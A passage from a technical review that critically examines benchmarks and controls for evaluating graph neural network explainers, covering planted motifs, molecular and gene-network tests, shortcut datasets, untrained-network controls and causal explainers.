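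The results also depend on how many edges the evaluator keeps. Evaluators usually keep as many as the motif has, a number that someone explaining a real prediction could not know. GNNExplainer recovered 52% of the cycle edges in Tree-Cycles with six edges and 97% with 20. Keeping only six edges also changed the predicted class for 66% of the top nodes in BA-Shapes. Over the whole dataset, it changed the class for 19% of GNNExplainer's explanations, 18% of PGExplainer's and 39% of CF-GNNExplainer's. The 39% is weaker evidence against CF-GNNExplainer, because that method searches for edges whose removal changes the prediction, and those edges need not be sufficient to produce it.

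Some evidence supports checking explanations against planted motifs. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) ranked explainers by a score that combines necessity and sufficiency, and separately by their agreement with the accepted explanations. The two rankings were strongly correlated on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of molecules. This would be surprising if the models ignored the motifs altogether, but it is compatible with models that use only a triangle within the house motif, since an explainer that finds the house also finds the triangle.

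### Better benchmarks

Faber and colleagues still tested explainers against known answers. They distrusted tests that remove parts of real graphs, because of distribution shift and because the rest of the graph may contain a substitute for the removed part. To avoid the pitfalls above, they built three synthetic benchmarks called infection, community and negative evidence. According to Chaszczewicz, gradient-based methods gave mixed results on these benchmarks, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer did poorly, and no method did well on all three.

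GraphXAI, a software library with its own graph generator, follows the same recommendations. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, used it to compare eight explainers on synthetic and real data, with graphs that each have one known explanation. The explainers failed when that explanation was large. SubgraphX did best on the generated graphs, but gradient methods did best on three real datasets that the researchers had adapted to have unique explanations. Having a unique explanation avoids the problem of redundant evidence in the data, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses that explanation. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a weak model may follow "an entirely different rationale".

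Other comparisons disagree about which explainer is best. Amara, Ying and colleagues drew up a decision tree for choosing an explainer for each purpose, but Chaszczewicz notes that when the group tried it on a new dataset, the best method was not among the tree's recommendations.

The most ambitious repair uses real molecules. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, took 50,000 molecules with an average of about 35 atoms from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds. They defined seven yes-or-no tasks whose answers a program can read off the structure:

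- whether the molecule contains boron
- whether it contains phosphorus
- whether it contains any halogen (fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine)
- whether it contains an indole, a particular pair of fused rings
- whether it contains any of a list of structures, known as PAINS, that often cause false positives in drug screening
- whether it has more than four rings
- whether it has a ring of more than six atoms

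Here the structure causes the label by definition, whereas in the mutagenicity data the label comes from an experiment on bacteria and chemists supply the explanation afterwards.

B-XAIC also scores explanations of the class predicted by default. If a molecule has no boron, no atom explains the answer "no boron" better than any other, so the explainer should give all atoms similar scores. The explainer gets 1 for that molecule if none of its scores is an outlier and 0 otherwise. Where there is a pattern to find, the benchmark scores the explanation by ROC AUC. The table gives results for atoms, averaged over the tasks, with GIN as the model. The last row is a calculation of what a completely blank explanation would get, which was not one of the tested methods.

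| Explainer | Pattern present (chance is 0.5) | Pattern absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| The same score for every atom | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Gradient methods find the patterns fairly well but also highlight atoms when there is no pattern to find. GNNExplainer does better when there is no pattern but barely beats chance when there is one. A blank explanation, which highlights no atoms, has a higher average score than all eight methods the study tested on atoms, so the average is a poor guide to choosing an explainer. For edges, the best average was only 0.54, and PGExplainer scored 0.21.

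Proszewska and colleagues infer from GIN's near-perfect performance that it follows appropriate chemical principles. This still assumes that an accurate model relies on the features that define the class. The inference is most convincing for single atoms, because each atom's element is among the model's inputs. GIN's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 99.9% for boron, phosphorus and halogens. Even so, a model could recognise boron partly from the atoms that usually surround it.

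The inference is much weaker for large rings, which only 5.5% of the molecules have. If the F1 scores are averages over both classes, weighted by class size, then a model that always answers "no" would score about 91.8%. The published numbers fit this reading, since ProtGNN, a self-explaining model, scored 91.63% with each of three underlying architectures. GIN scored 92.98%. An explainer that does not mark the large ring may be right about such a model, because the model may not use the ring.

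The requirement of equal scores is also questionable. A GNN that detects boron might give carbon a small negative contribution and oxygen a larger negative one, without either ever changing the prediction. An explainer that reported these contributions faithfully could fail the test on every molecule without boron. To settle such cases, researchers need a model whose computation they know, which is one reason they have planted shortcuts or translated GNNs into decision trees.

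### Four planted signals in small gene networks

Biologists want explainers to find the genes that drive a disease. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026), Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues tested four explainers on planted signals and then on breast cancer data.

The synthetic graphs have 8 to 12 nodes, each representing a gene. Each node carries one number for the gene's activity, which is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 unless the node belongs to the signal. Each of the four tasks has 300 graphs. In the first, a single driver node is high in one class and low in the other. In the second, a hub node shifts by 0.8 and its neighbours by 2. In the third, five connected nodes forming a pathway shift together, and the label depends on their average. In the fourth, the signal grows along a cascade of five nodes, whose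 weights rise from 0.5 to 1.5. Higgins and colleagues report that a GNN with three rounds of message passing reached perfect test accuracy on all four tasks. They then measured the share of total absolute attribution that fell on the signal nodes in 20 test graphs.

| Task | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | GNNExplainer | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single driver | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Hub | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
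| Pathway | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Cascade | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

In the pathway and cascade tasks, five of 12 nodes carry the signal, so equal scores for all nodes would put 0.42 of the total score on it. Saliency and GNNExplainer did only slightly better. GNNExplainer nevertheless ranked a signal node first in every pathway graph. Higgins and colleagues suggest that GNNExplainer finds a subset of nodes sufficient for the prediction, and that Integrated Gradients and LRP are more faithful because they recover the distributed signal.

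Another interpretation fits the pathway results equally well. Suppose each signal node shifts by 1 and the GNN adds up all 12 nodes with equal weights. The noise almost never outweighs the signal, so this model is almost always right. Its gradients are all equal, so saliency scores 0.42. Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the node's value, and the signal nodes have larger values, so it scores about 0.75. These scores are close to the 0.46 and 0.73 in the table, yet this model depends on the noise nodes as much as on the signal nodes. Saliency would then be correctly describing the model's sensitivity, and the higher score for Integrated Gradients would reflect the size of the inputs.

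The tasks also contain redundant evidence. In the hub task, a neighbour's value is about 2 in one class and −2 in the other, with noise of 0.3, so the GNN can reach perfect accuracy using any single neighbour and doesn't need to use them all.

The paper reports perfect GNN accuracy on the single-driver task in its main results, but 80% in a comparison of LRP rules. The version of LRP used throughout the paper also ranked the driver first in 70% of graphs in the main results, but in 27% in the comparison. The two sets of numbers probably come from different trained models. A GNN that misclassifies a fifth of the graphs does not follow a rule that depends on one node alone, so the 27% is weak evidence against LRP.

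It is unclear whether the signal nodes cause the label, though the benchmark scores are the same either way. The paper defines the label as the sign of a score computed from the signal nodes, which would make them causes. But it also says that the researchers shifted the nodes according to the label, in which case the label comes first and the nodes are effects of it, like node $a$ in the three-node example.

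### Beside the cancer genes

The second half of the study uses 1,222 tissue samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), 1,109 from breast tumours and 113 from nearby normal tissue. Higgins and colleagues placed each sample's activity values for thousands of genes on a network whose 100,000 edges join proteins that interact, and trained a GNN to separate tumour from normal tissue. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was 89.7% on validation data. They then examined the scores around four well-known cancer genes, TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC, all hubs with hundreds of neighbours or more.

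Three of the four explainers gave these genes a score of exactly zero. With Integrated Gradients, the average score around BRCA1 was 0.047 one step away, 0.022 at two steps and 0.0014 at three. LRP's scores followed a flatter version of the same pattern, peaking at two steps for BRCA1. GNNExplainer's scores rose with distance, from 0.005 at one step to 0.066 at four. Only saliency sometimes scored the gene itself above its neighbourhood. It gave ESR1 a score of 0.040, compared with a neighbourhood average of 0.004.

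Higgins and colleagues call the pattern of Integrated Gradients and LRP the "eye of the storm" and infer that disease signals spread over a hub's neighbourhood. A simpler explanation for the exact zeros may be that the four genes' values were missing from the data and recorded as zero. Each score averages absolute values over many samples, so it can be zero only if it is zero in every sample. Integrated Gradients and LRP give zero to an input whose value is zero, and GNNExplainer's mask has no effect on such an input, but the gradient can still be nonzero. Missing values recorded as zero would therefore produce this contrast between the explainers. Anyone with the data could check this conjecture by looking at the four genes' values. If it holds, the genes can still be causes of the prediction in the sense that changing their values would change the output, like node C in the four-node example.

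The high scores next to the hubs are also less widespread than the averages suggest. With Integrated Gradients, genes in MYC's neighbourhood scored 11 times as high on average as genes outside it, but a random gene from the neighbourhood outscored a random gene from outside only 26% of the time. A few neighbours with very high scores raise the average, while most score low.

To search for new disease hubs, Higgins and colleagues divided the average score one and two steps from a gene by the average score farther away. By this measure, Integrated Gradients alone ranked ESR1 20th, MYC 27th, TP53 79th and BRCA1 900th among about 11,000 genes. Combining the rankings of several explainers with tuned weights raised TP53 to 5th and BRCA1 to 72nd, but lowered ESR1 to 70th and MYC to 54th. The researchers had designed the measure after seeing the pattern around these same four genes, so the ranks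 are not an independent test.

They also checked whether the measure simply rewards well-connected genes, and concluded that the consensus reduces this bias. The number of connections explained 20% of the variance in the Integrated Gradients scores and 2% in the consensus scores. Those figures come from a straight-line fit, which a few extreme scores can distort, and TP53's tuned consensus score is more than 11 times that of any of the other three genes. In the rankings, which are what a biologist would use, the bias increased. Their correlation with the number of connections was 0.72 for Integrated Gradients and 0.79 for the tuned consensus.

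The consensus also favoured pathways known from cancer biology, such as growth-factor and immune signalling, while the top genes from Integrated Gradients mostly concerned protein synthesis. Higgins and colleagues prefer the consensus for this reason. But a classifier may well separate tumours from normal tissue by their protein synthesis, in which case the Integrated Gradients list is more faithful to the classifier, even if it is less interesting.

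None of these results identifies a cause of the label. Mutations in TP53 can cause cancer, but the data record gene activity in tissue that is already cancerous, and the activity of TP53's neighbours may be a consequence of the tumour. The results are also only indirect evidence of what causes the prediction, because Higgins and colleagues don't change the genes' values and rerun the model. They present their hubs as hypotheses and ask for tests of the model, controls with equally connected genes and independent biological evidence before anyone draws conclusions about mechanisms.

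### Untrained networks match known biology too

Agreement with known biology is weak evidence about a model if a network that has learned nothing agrees as well. In *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing* (December 2026), Grundy ran this control on a cancer classifier that is not a GNN. The classifier identifies 33 types of tumour from the activity of 60,660 genes with 93.1% accuracy.

Grundy scored genes by gradient times input, a simpler relative of Integrated Gradients. The top genes included KLK3, which is typical of the prostate, ALB of the liver, TG of the thyroid and SFTPB of the lung. The gene lists had 54 significant associations with a database of known gene signatures, compared with an average of 14.9 for random genes of similar activity. But the scores of untrained networks also gave significant associations with the right tissues, and so did ranking genes by average activity.

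An untrained network's gradients are essentially random, so multiplying them by the input tends to give the largest products to the genes with the largest values. Liver tissue makes large amounts of albumin, the protein that ALB encodes, so ALB ranks high for liver tumours whether or not the network has learned to recognise them.

To distinguish between the rankings, Grundy replaced the values of the top ten genes for each tumour type and measured how much the classifier's margin for the correct type fell.

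| Source of the ranking | Fall in margin (logits) |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, trained network | 29.3 |
| Gradient times input, trained network | 28.6 |
| Untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average activity | 17.1 |
| Saliency, or random genes of similar activity | Less than 1 |

This is an intervention on the input, so it concerns causes of the prediction. It shows that the trained rankings contain information about the classifier that the control rankings lack. The control is necessary because a ranking from a network that has learned nothing achieves 70% of the fall of 28.6. The top genes are still not causes of cancer. Grundy concludes that the recovered signatures mostly reflect the tissue where a tumour arose, not processes specific to malignancy. The lists were also unstable. Retraining from a different random start gave an average overlap of 0.23, which means that two lists of equal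 length share a little over a third of their genes.

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues applied this control to image classifiers, randomising the weights of trained classifiers and, in a second test, training classifiers on random labels. As Chaszczewicz recounts, only two of the explanation methods they tried fully passed both tests, and the others produced pictures that looked much the same as before. Later work qualified this result. A method that fails may still respond to the weights on other tasks, because the failure can come from how a particular architecture processes a particular kind of image. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly for comparing explanations with those of randomly initialised networks. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

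Networks trained on shuffled labels are a stricter control because they have been trained but have learned nothing true about the classes. The melanoma study trained 18 such networks, and its method found statistically significant effects in them too. The study therefore recommends judging an effect by how far it exceeds the range found in these networks.

*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) is more cautious about agreement with known biology. Six of the 100 genetic variants that its method ranked highest were at sites already linked to the disease, compared with 1.7 expected by chance, and the scores fell towards chance when the researchers randomised the model's weights. They still treat the agreement as a consistency check, not as evidence that the scores are valid, partly because it could reflect the quality of the model rather than that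 of the explanation.

Another reason to run the control on GNNs is that the graph itself affects the scores. Suppose each node in the four-node row A–B–C–D adds its neighbors' features to its own, and the readout sums the results. The output is $2x_A + 3x_B + 3x_C + 2x_D$, so the two middle nodes count for more, even without training, only because they have more connections. Connectivity varies far more in a protein network, where some genes are connected to thousands of others. Running the breast cancer analysis on an untrained GNN with the same network and samples would show whether the high scores around TP53 depend on anything the classifier learned.

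## Tests that plant a shortcut or change the test data

Planting a motif in the data tests an explainer fairly only if the model uses the motif, and a model can be accurate without using it. Some researchers therefore plant a shortcut, train a model that relies on it, and check whether the explainer marks it. The correct explanation of the prediction is then the shortcut, so an explainer that marks only the cause of the label fails the test.

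### Base graphs that give away the motif

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, built a dataset of 18,000 graphs called Spurious-Motif, or SPMotif. Each graph joins a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel) to a motif (a cycle, a house or a crane), and the motif alone determines the label. In the training graphs, each motif has a preferred base, which it gets with probability $b$, and it gets each of the other two with probability $(1-b)/2$. At $b = 0.9$, a model that uses only the base is right 90% of the time. The test graphs pair bases and motifs at random.

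The study covers only models that compute their own masks, not post-hoc explainers. The results for a graph attention network were as follows.

| Training graphs | Test accuracy | Share of the five top-ranked edges that lie in the motif |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 43.1% | 0.183 |
| $b = 0.5$ | 39.4% | 0.183 |
| $b = 0.7$ | 37.4% | 0.182 |
| $b = 0.9$ | 33.5% | 0.134 |

Guessing among three classes gives 33.3%, so the model trained at $b = 0.9$ was close to chance once the bases were random. But the bias accounts for only about ten points of the lost accuracy. Accuracy was low even after balanced training, perhaps because the test set also includes larger bases. Wu and colleagues treat a smaller share of motif edges as a worse explanation. But if the model at $b = 0.9$ relies on the base, a faithful mask should contain fewer motif edges, so the fall from 0.182 to 0.134 may reflect that reliance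 rather than a worse explanation.

Zhao and colleagues used the same idea to test a post-hoc explainer. Their dataset, MixMotif, has 3,000 graphs and replaces the crane with a grid. A mix ratio $\gamma$ sets the strength of the bias:

$$P(\text{preferred base}) = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\gamma$$

At $\gamma = 0$ all three bases are equally likely. At $\gamma = 0.7$ the preferred base has a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. Zhao and colleagues trained one GNN on each version, then applied PGExplainer with and without alignment. Alignment is an extra loss term they designed to make the model's internal representation of an explanation resemble that of the original graph. The motif score in the table is the ROC AUC for motif edges.

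| | Model trained on unbiased graphs | Model trained on biased graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unbiased graphs | 98.2% | 76.5% |
| Accuracy on biased graphs | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Motif score, PGExplainer | 0.711 | 0.748 |
| Motif score, PGExplainer with alignment | 0.795 | 0.266 |

PGExplainer marked the motif about as strongly in both models. With alignment, it marked the base instead when explaining the biased model. Zhao and colleagues conclude that ordinary PGExplainer concealed the bias and that alignment exposed it. They report no MixMotif results for GNNExplainer, so we don't know whether it would have found the shortcut.

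The accuracies make this conclusion less certain. One in five biased graphs has the wrong base for its motif, so a model with 99.4% accuracy must classify at least 97% of those graphs correctly, which it cannot do without using the motif. The error rate also rose from 0.6% on the biased graphs to 23.5% on the unbiased ones. A given pairing of motif and base is at most 3.3 times as common in the unbiased graphs, so if the two test sets differed only in their pairings, the error rate could have risen to only about 2%. Some other difference between the sets probably caused most of the increase. The biased model may therefore have relied mainly on the motif, in which case ordinary PGExplainer described it better than the aligned version did. One could test this by keeping each motif, swapping its base and recording how much the output changes.

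### Decoy edges in a citation network

The benchmark *BAGEL* plants edges, called decoys, in real citation networks. It connects each node that a GNN misclassifies to ten training nodes that share its true label. After retraining the GNN, the benchmark checks whether explainers find the decoys around the nodes that the model now classifies correctly. On the Cora network, a retrained GCN correctly classified 79 of the 88 nodes it had previously misclassified.

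GNNExplainer did best. Its 20 top-ranked nodes included 84% of the decoys for the GCN and 88% for a graph attention network, compared with 32% and 49% for Integrated Gradients.

*BAGEL* takes the switch from a wrong to a right prediction as evidence that the model used the decoys. This is better evidence than accuracy on a planted motif. But retraining changes the whole model, and a node near the boundary between two classes might have switched without the decoys. Removing the decoys from the retrained model's input would show whether the prediction depends on them. Fewer than ten decoys may also be enough to produce the right prediction, so an explainer that marks only four could have found enough of them.

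### A planted node feature

In *GRAFT*, Sahoo and Mishra (2026) tested whether an explainer finds a planted node feature. Their method ranks features by their importance to a whole class. It picks ten varied nodes from the class, computes Integrated Gradients for each with a baseline of zeros, and averages the absolute scores.

For the test, they added a feature $z$ that is 1 for 95% of the nodes in one class and for 5% of all other nodes:

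$$P(z = 1 \mid \text{target class}) = 0.95, \qquad P(z = 1 \mid \text{other classes}) = 0.05$$

Sahoo and Mishra then trained a new GNN and checked where GRAFT ranked $z$ for the target class. They tested 11 pairs of dataset and model, using six datasets and either a GCN or a graph attention network. GRAFT ranked $z$ first in nine pairs, second in one and third in one. With a GCN on Cora, $z$ stayed in the top 20 even when they weakened the association to 60% against 40%.

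This experiment cannot separate features the model relies on from features that are merely frequent in the training data, because $z$ is meant to be both relied on and frequent. A baseline that ignores the model and ranks features by their average value within the class would put $z$ first unless some other feature is present in more than 95% of the class. Sahoo and Mishra say the experiment does separate the two kinds of feature, but they concede later in the paper, and again in the appendix, that frequency would also detect the planted feature. They don't report the rank that frequency would give it.

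Their reply is that GRAFT's gradients also confirm that the GNN uses the feature. That is partly right, since Integrated Gradients gives exactly zero to a feature that the model ignores. But trained weights are rarely exactly zero, so nearly every feature that is present would pass this check. What matters is the high rank, and frequency contributes to that directly. Integrated Gradients multiplies a gradient by the feature's value, so in a linear model GRAFT's score for a yes-or-no feature is

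$$|\text{weight}| \times \text{share of the chosen nodes that have the feature}.$$

Suppose $z$ has a weight of 1 and appears in 95% of the nodes, while a certain word has a weight of 3 and appears in 20%. Then $z$ scores 0.95 and the word 0.6, although adding or removing the word changes the output three times as much. This ranking is reasonable for measuring what contributes most to the class on average. But a feature as common as $z$ can rank high with only a modest weight, and it might also rank near the top for an untrained network.

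Sahoo and Mishra don't report changing $z$ and measuring the effect on the output, so the models' reliance on it is unconfirmed. The models probably do rely on $z$ in most of the 11 pairs, because training is likely to pick up a feature that is right 95% of the time. The GCN on the Squirrel dataset is a doubtful case, although GRAFT ranked $z$ third there. A GCN averages over neighbours, and nodes in Squirrel have dozens of them, of which only about a fifth share the node's label, so averaging would remove most of the information $z$ carries about a node.

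The paper does report interventions on ordinary features. Hiding GRAFT's top 20 features per class reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora by 19.4 percentage points, compared with 18.9 for the most frequent features and 5.2 for random ones. Hiding GRAFT's features reduced accuracy more than hiding the most frequent ones on three of five datasets, and less on the other two. When the model classified using only the chosen features, GRAFT's list did better than the frequency list on four of the five, by up to 12 points. So GRAFT's choices do reflect something about the model beyond how frequent the features are, but the planted-feature test doesn't show this.

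### Four features that would decide

The base in MixMotif, the decoys in *BAGEL* and the feature in GRAFT all separate the classes and are meant to influence the prediction. An explainer would mark them whether it finds features that separate the classes or features that influence the prediction. A decisive test also needs features that have only one of these properties.

Adding one node to the three-node example provides them. As before, $y$ is the label, $d$ is noise, and the nodes carry $a = y + d$, $b = d$ and $c = y$. The new node $e$ carries independent noise. The model computes $a - b$, and the experimenter fixes the weights of $c$ and $e$ at zero during training so that they can't influence it. The table gives the ranks expected under each hypothesis about the explainer, where 1 is the most important and a range such as 1–2 is a tie.

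| What the explainer tracks | $a$ (separates the classes, used) | $b$ (does not separate, used) | $c$ (separates, cannot be used) | $e$ (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of the prediction | 1–2 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| Class separation | 2 | 3–4 | 1 | 3–4 |
| Only features with both properties | 1 | 2–4 | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| Features with either property | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 4 |
| Something else, such as position in the graph | Unrelated to the two properties | Unrelated | Unrelated | Unrelated |

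The ranks of nodes $b$ and $c$ distinguish the main hypotheses. An explainer of the model should rank the suppressor $b$ above $c$, while a detector of class differences should rank $c$ above $b$. The tests above include only features like node $a$, which gets a high rank under all of the first four hypotheses.

The design needs some precautions:

- The experimenter should confirm reliance before looking at any explanation, by changing each feature in every test graph and recomputing the output. Changing $a$ or $b$ by 1 should move the output by 1, and changing $c$ or $e$ should do nothing. Training may not produce the intended model, and then the predicted ranks are wrong.
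- The features should have similar frequencies and sizes. Otherwise a method that multiplies gradients by values may favour one of them for that reason alone.
- The nodes should have similar numbers of connections, because well-connected nodes can score highly even in an untrained network.
- It matters where the model discards $c$. If the first layer ignores it, no trace of it reaches the later layers, and most explainers will pass easily. If only the last layer ignores it, $c$ remains in the internal vectors that PGExplainer reads and that alignment compares, so the test is much harder for them.

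In node classification, an experimenter can also make a feature unusable by placing it three steps away from the node to be classified and giving the GNN only two rounds of message passing.

No published study appears to have run all four cells on a GNN explainer. The closest match for $b$ is the suppressor benchmark of Wilming, Budding and colleagues, which used linear classifiers and small images. MixMotif nearly provides a version of $c$. The base separates the classes in its biased graphs, but the model trained on unbiased graphs hardly uses the base, judging by its 97.8% accuracy on the unbiased graphs. Training PGExplainer on that model and the biased graphs would show whether it marks the base anyway. The comparison would be less informative for GNNExplainer, because it explains each graph separately, without using how often a base occurs with a motif.

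### Random weights and shuffled labels

The controls with random weights and shuffled labels from the previous section approximate the cells for $c$ and $b$ without planting anything.

A network with random weights has not learned to use the differences between the classes, though the data still contain them. If an explainer still marks the same motif, it is responding to the data or to the architecture. *Deep Integrated Explanations* (2023) applies a version of this test to image classifiers, randomising the layers one at a time, starting from the output.

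A model that has memorised shuffled labels relies on features that separate the shuffled classes only by chance. An explainer that identifies the features a model uses should therefore give different explanations for this model than for one trained on the true labels, and interventions should confirm them.

Passing either test is only weak evidence that an explainer is accurate, since it can respond to the weights and still misreport their effect. An accurate explainer can also fail the layer-by-layer version. According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022), randomising only the top layers leaves much of the network's activity intact, so a precise explanation should stay partly the same. A method that adds random noise to its explanations can score better on this test because its output changes more.

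These tests are rare for GNNs. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool that explains GNN weather forecasts, includes a weight-randomisation check. Its model predicts quantities such as temperature, so the check does not concern differences between classes. No test of a GNN explainer with fully shuffled labels seems to exist. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues (2020) came closest. According to *BAGEL*, they damaged the training data and measured how each explainer responded as the model got worse.

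*GNN-VIEW* also gives an example of a suspected shortcut that nobody planted. The model badly mispredicted rainfall at one location during Hurricane Laura in 2020. Integrated Gradients assigned the most importance to upper-atmosphere temperature and geopotential (a measure related to air pressure), and little or none to moisture and wind, which are known to drive rainfall. Lucatelli and colleagues hypothesize that the model predicts rain from large-scale circulation. A first test would be to change the moisture values and rerun the forecast.

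### Accuracy on changed data as a score for explanations

Another group of tests changes the data and measures accuracy. If accuracy falls when only the shortcut changes and the model stays fixed, that is evidence that the model relied on the shortcut. Measuring the accuracy of a new model trained with the help of an explanation doesn't test whether the original model relied on the shortcut.

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (February 2026) takes the second approach. It trains a new GNN with a penalty on the gradients of all nodes outside the explanation, which pushes the model to rely on the nodes inside it. It then tests this guided model on graphs unlike the training graphs, for instance heavier molecules or graphs with more motifs. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the relative gain over a GNN trained without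 guidance:

$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{guided}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{unguided}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{unguided}}} \times 100\%$$

The study trained 11,200 models on two synthetic and two molecular datasets. Guiding a graph attention network with ground-truth explanations improved accuracy in all the main results, by 0.01% to 10.58%. With a GIN, guidance reduced accuracy in two of the four weight ranges of one molecular dataset. On the mutagenicity molecules, explanations from most of the eight explainers helped, but less than the ground truth did.

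The published score is the best result over the three groups of graphs that the model was not trained on, so small gains are hard to interpret. If guidance had no effect and the three results were independent, the best of them would still be positive about seven times in eight.

On the synthetic triangle dataset, many explainers scored exactly zero, mainly because of how the study processed their output. The study found the connected pattern that occurred most often in an explainer's results and marked every copy of it in every graph, rather than using each explanation directly. For triangles, this pattern was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere. With every node marked as important, there was nothing to penalise, so the guided model was the same as the unguided one.

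The score is meant to show whether an explanation captures the causes of the label. It is a poor test of whether the explanation describes the original model, because an explainer can score lower for correctly reporting a shortcut than for wrongly reporting that the model uses the cause. Suppose that the biased MixMotif model, which is 76.5% accurate on unbiased graphs, relies mainly on the base. An explainer that reports this correctly would guide the new model towards the base. The new model would then be right on a third of unbiased graphs, for an EGS of −56%. An explainer that wrongly reported the motif could raise accuracy to about 98%, for an EGS of +28%.

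It is not a clean test for causes of the label either. A feature that doesn't cause the label, such as a reliable symptom, also helps if its relation to the label is the same in all the groups of graphs. The mutagenicity data add to this problem because the researchers removed all mutagenic molecules that contained none of the structures on a list of known toxic ones, and all non-mutagenic molecules that contained any. In the remaining data, the presence of these structures separates the classes perfectly, so guidance towards them should help whether or not they cause mutations.

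### Correcting a model through its explanations

Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, use explanations to repair a model. In their method, XIGL, published in August 2026, an expert looks at an explanation and marks the set $R$ of nodes that the GNN should rely on. Further training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{j \notin R} s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2},$$

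where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $s_j$ is the gradient at node $j$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the correction. The fraction is the share of the squared gradients that falls on nodes outside $R$. Dividing by the total keeps the model from meeting the requirement by shrinking all its gradients.

The experiments used two datasets with planted colours. In ER-color, one of two motifs determines the label. The training graphs also contain purple nodes in one class and cyan nodes in the other, but the test graphs contain neither colour. In CPatchMNIST, a graph version of handwritten digits, the colours of added patches reveal the digit in the training data but are random in the test data. The experiments used the known right answers in place of an expert. The table gives test accuracy with its standard deviation over five runs. GraphSAGE is another message-passing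 architecture.

| Model | ER-color, uncorrected | ER-color, corrected | CPatchMNIST, uncorrected | CPatchMNIST, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60.4 ± 11.4% | 71.2 ± 20.7% | 26.3 ± 12.6% | 30.6 ± 2.9% |
| GIN | 52.9 ± 4.2% | 74.2 ± 21.2% | 0.2 ± 0.1% | 33.4 ± 1.1% |
| GraphSAGE | 56.8 ± 14.2% | 70.5 ± 17.8% | 31.5 ± 6.9% | 30.7 ± 1.9% |
| Graph attention network | 50.9 ± 4.2% | 74.3 ± 18.7% | 22.6 ± 3.9% | 25.3 ± 9.4% |

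On ER-color, the uncorrected models were close to the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that they relied on the colours. Correction raised average accuracy by 11 to 23 points, but the large spreads mean that it worked much better in some runs than others. On CPatchMNIST the gains were smaller, except for GIN's, and GraphSAGE got slightly worse. GIN's uncorrected accuracy of 0.2% is odd, because guessing among ten digits gives 10% and a model that followed random colours should do about as well. That figure would make sense if the test colours almost always pointed to a wrong digit, or if the table gives a fraction where it should give a percentage.

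These gains show that the corrected models depend more on features that still predict the label when the colours change. They are little evidence of whether the explanations had identified what the original models used, because the correction came from the known answer. A small gradient also doesn't prove that a model ignores a node. The planted colours in ER-color have a value of 100, while ordinary colours have a value of 1, and the model's output may have levelled off at 100. Younesian and colleagues acknowledge that correcting an unfaithful explanation may not improve the model.

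The content of the explanations does matter in one part of the study, where XIGL saves the expert's time by selecting fewer than a fifth of the training graphs for correction. One strategy selects the graphs whose gradients concentrate on the fewest nodes, on the theory that a model looks most certain when it uses a simple shortcut. Younesian and colleagues call this the most consistent strategy, but it beat random selection in only four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. On ER-color it did so only for the GCN, with 64.0% accuracy against 58.1%. The study reports only accuracy, not how highly the gradients ranked the coloured nodes before the correction or whether that rank fell afterwards.

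## Explainers built on causal models

Since 2021, researchers have published a series of explainers that they call causal, in contrast to GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and the gradient methods, which they describe as based on association. The contrast is misleading, because GNNExplainer also intervenes on a trained model by changing its input and observing the output. The newer methods compute a different quantity and, in some cases, add a causal model. Judging them requires knowing whether they are meant to find causes of the prediction or of the label, where their causal graph comes from, and whether their tests measure causation or the recovery of a motif.

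To find causes in nature, researchers often have to work out from limited data which variables influence which. A trained GNN poses no such problem. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* treats the network itself as the causal model. The edges $E$ and node features $X$ determine the first layer's vectors, each layer determines the next, and the last determines the output. Anyone can therefore set the edges to $E'$, run the model and read off the result:

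$$P\big(Y = \hat y \mid do(E = E'),\, X\big) = f_{\hat y}(E', X),$$

where $f_{\hat y}$ is the probability that the GNN gives to class $\hat y$. Nobody has to discover the causal graph, and no hidden variable can distort the effect, because the experimenter sets the input directly.

This is a good defence of causal claims about a prediction. It doesn't specify which edit to make, for example whether to delete an edge or suppress its message, and it doesn't apply to claims about what causes the label.

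### Deleting and adding single edges

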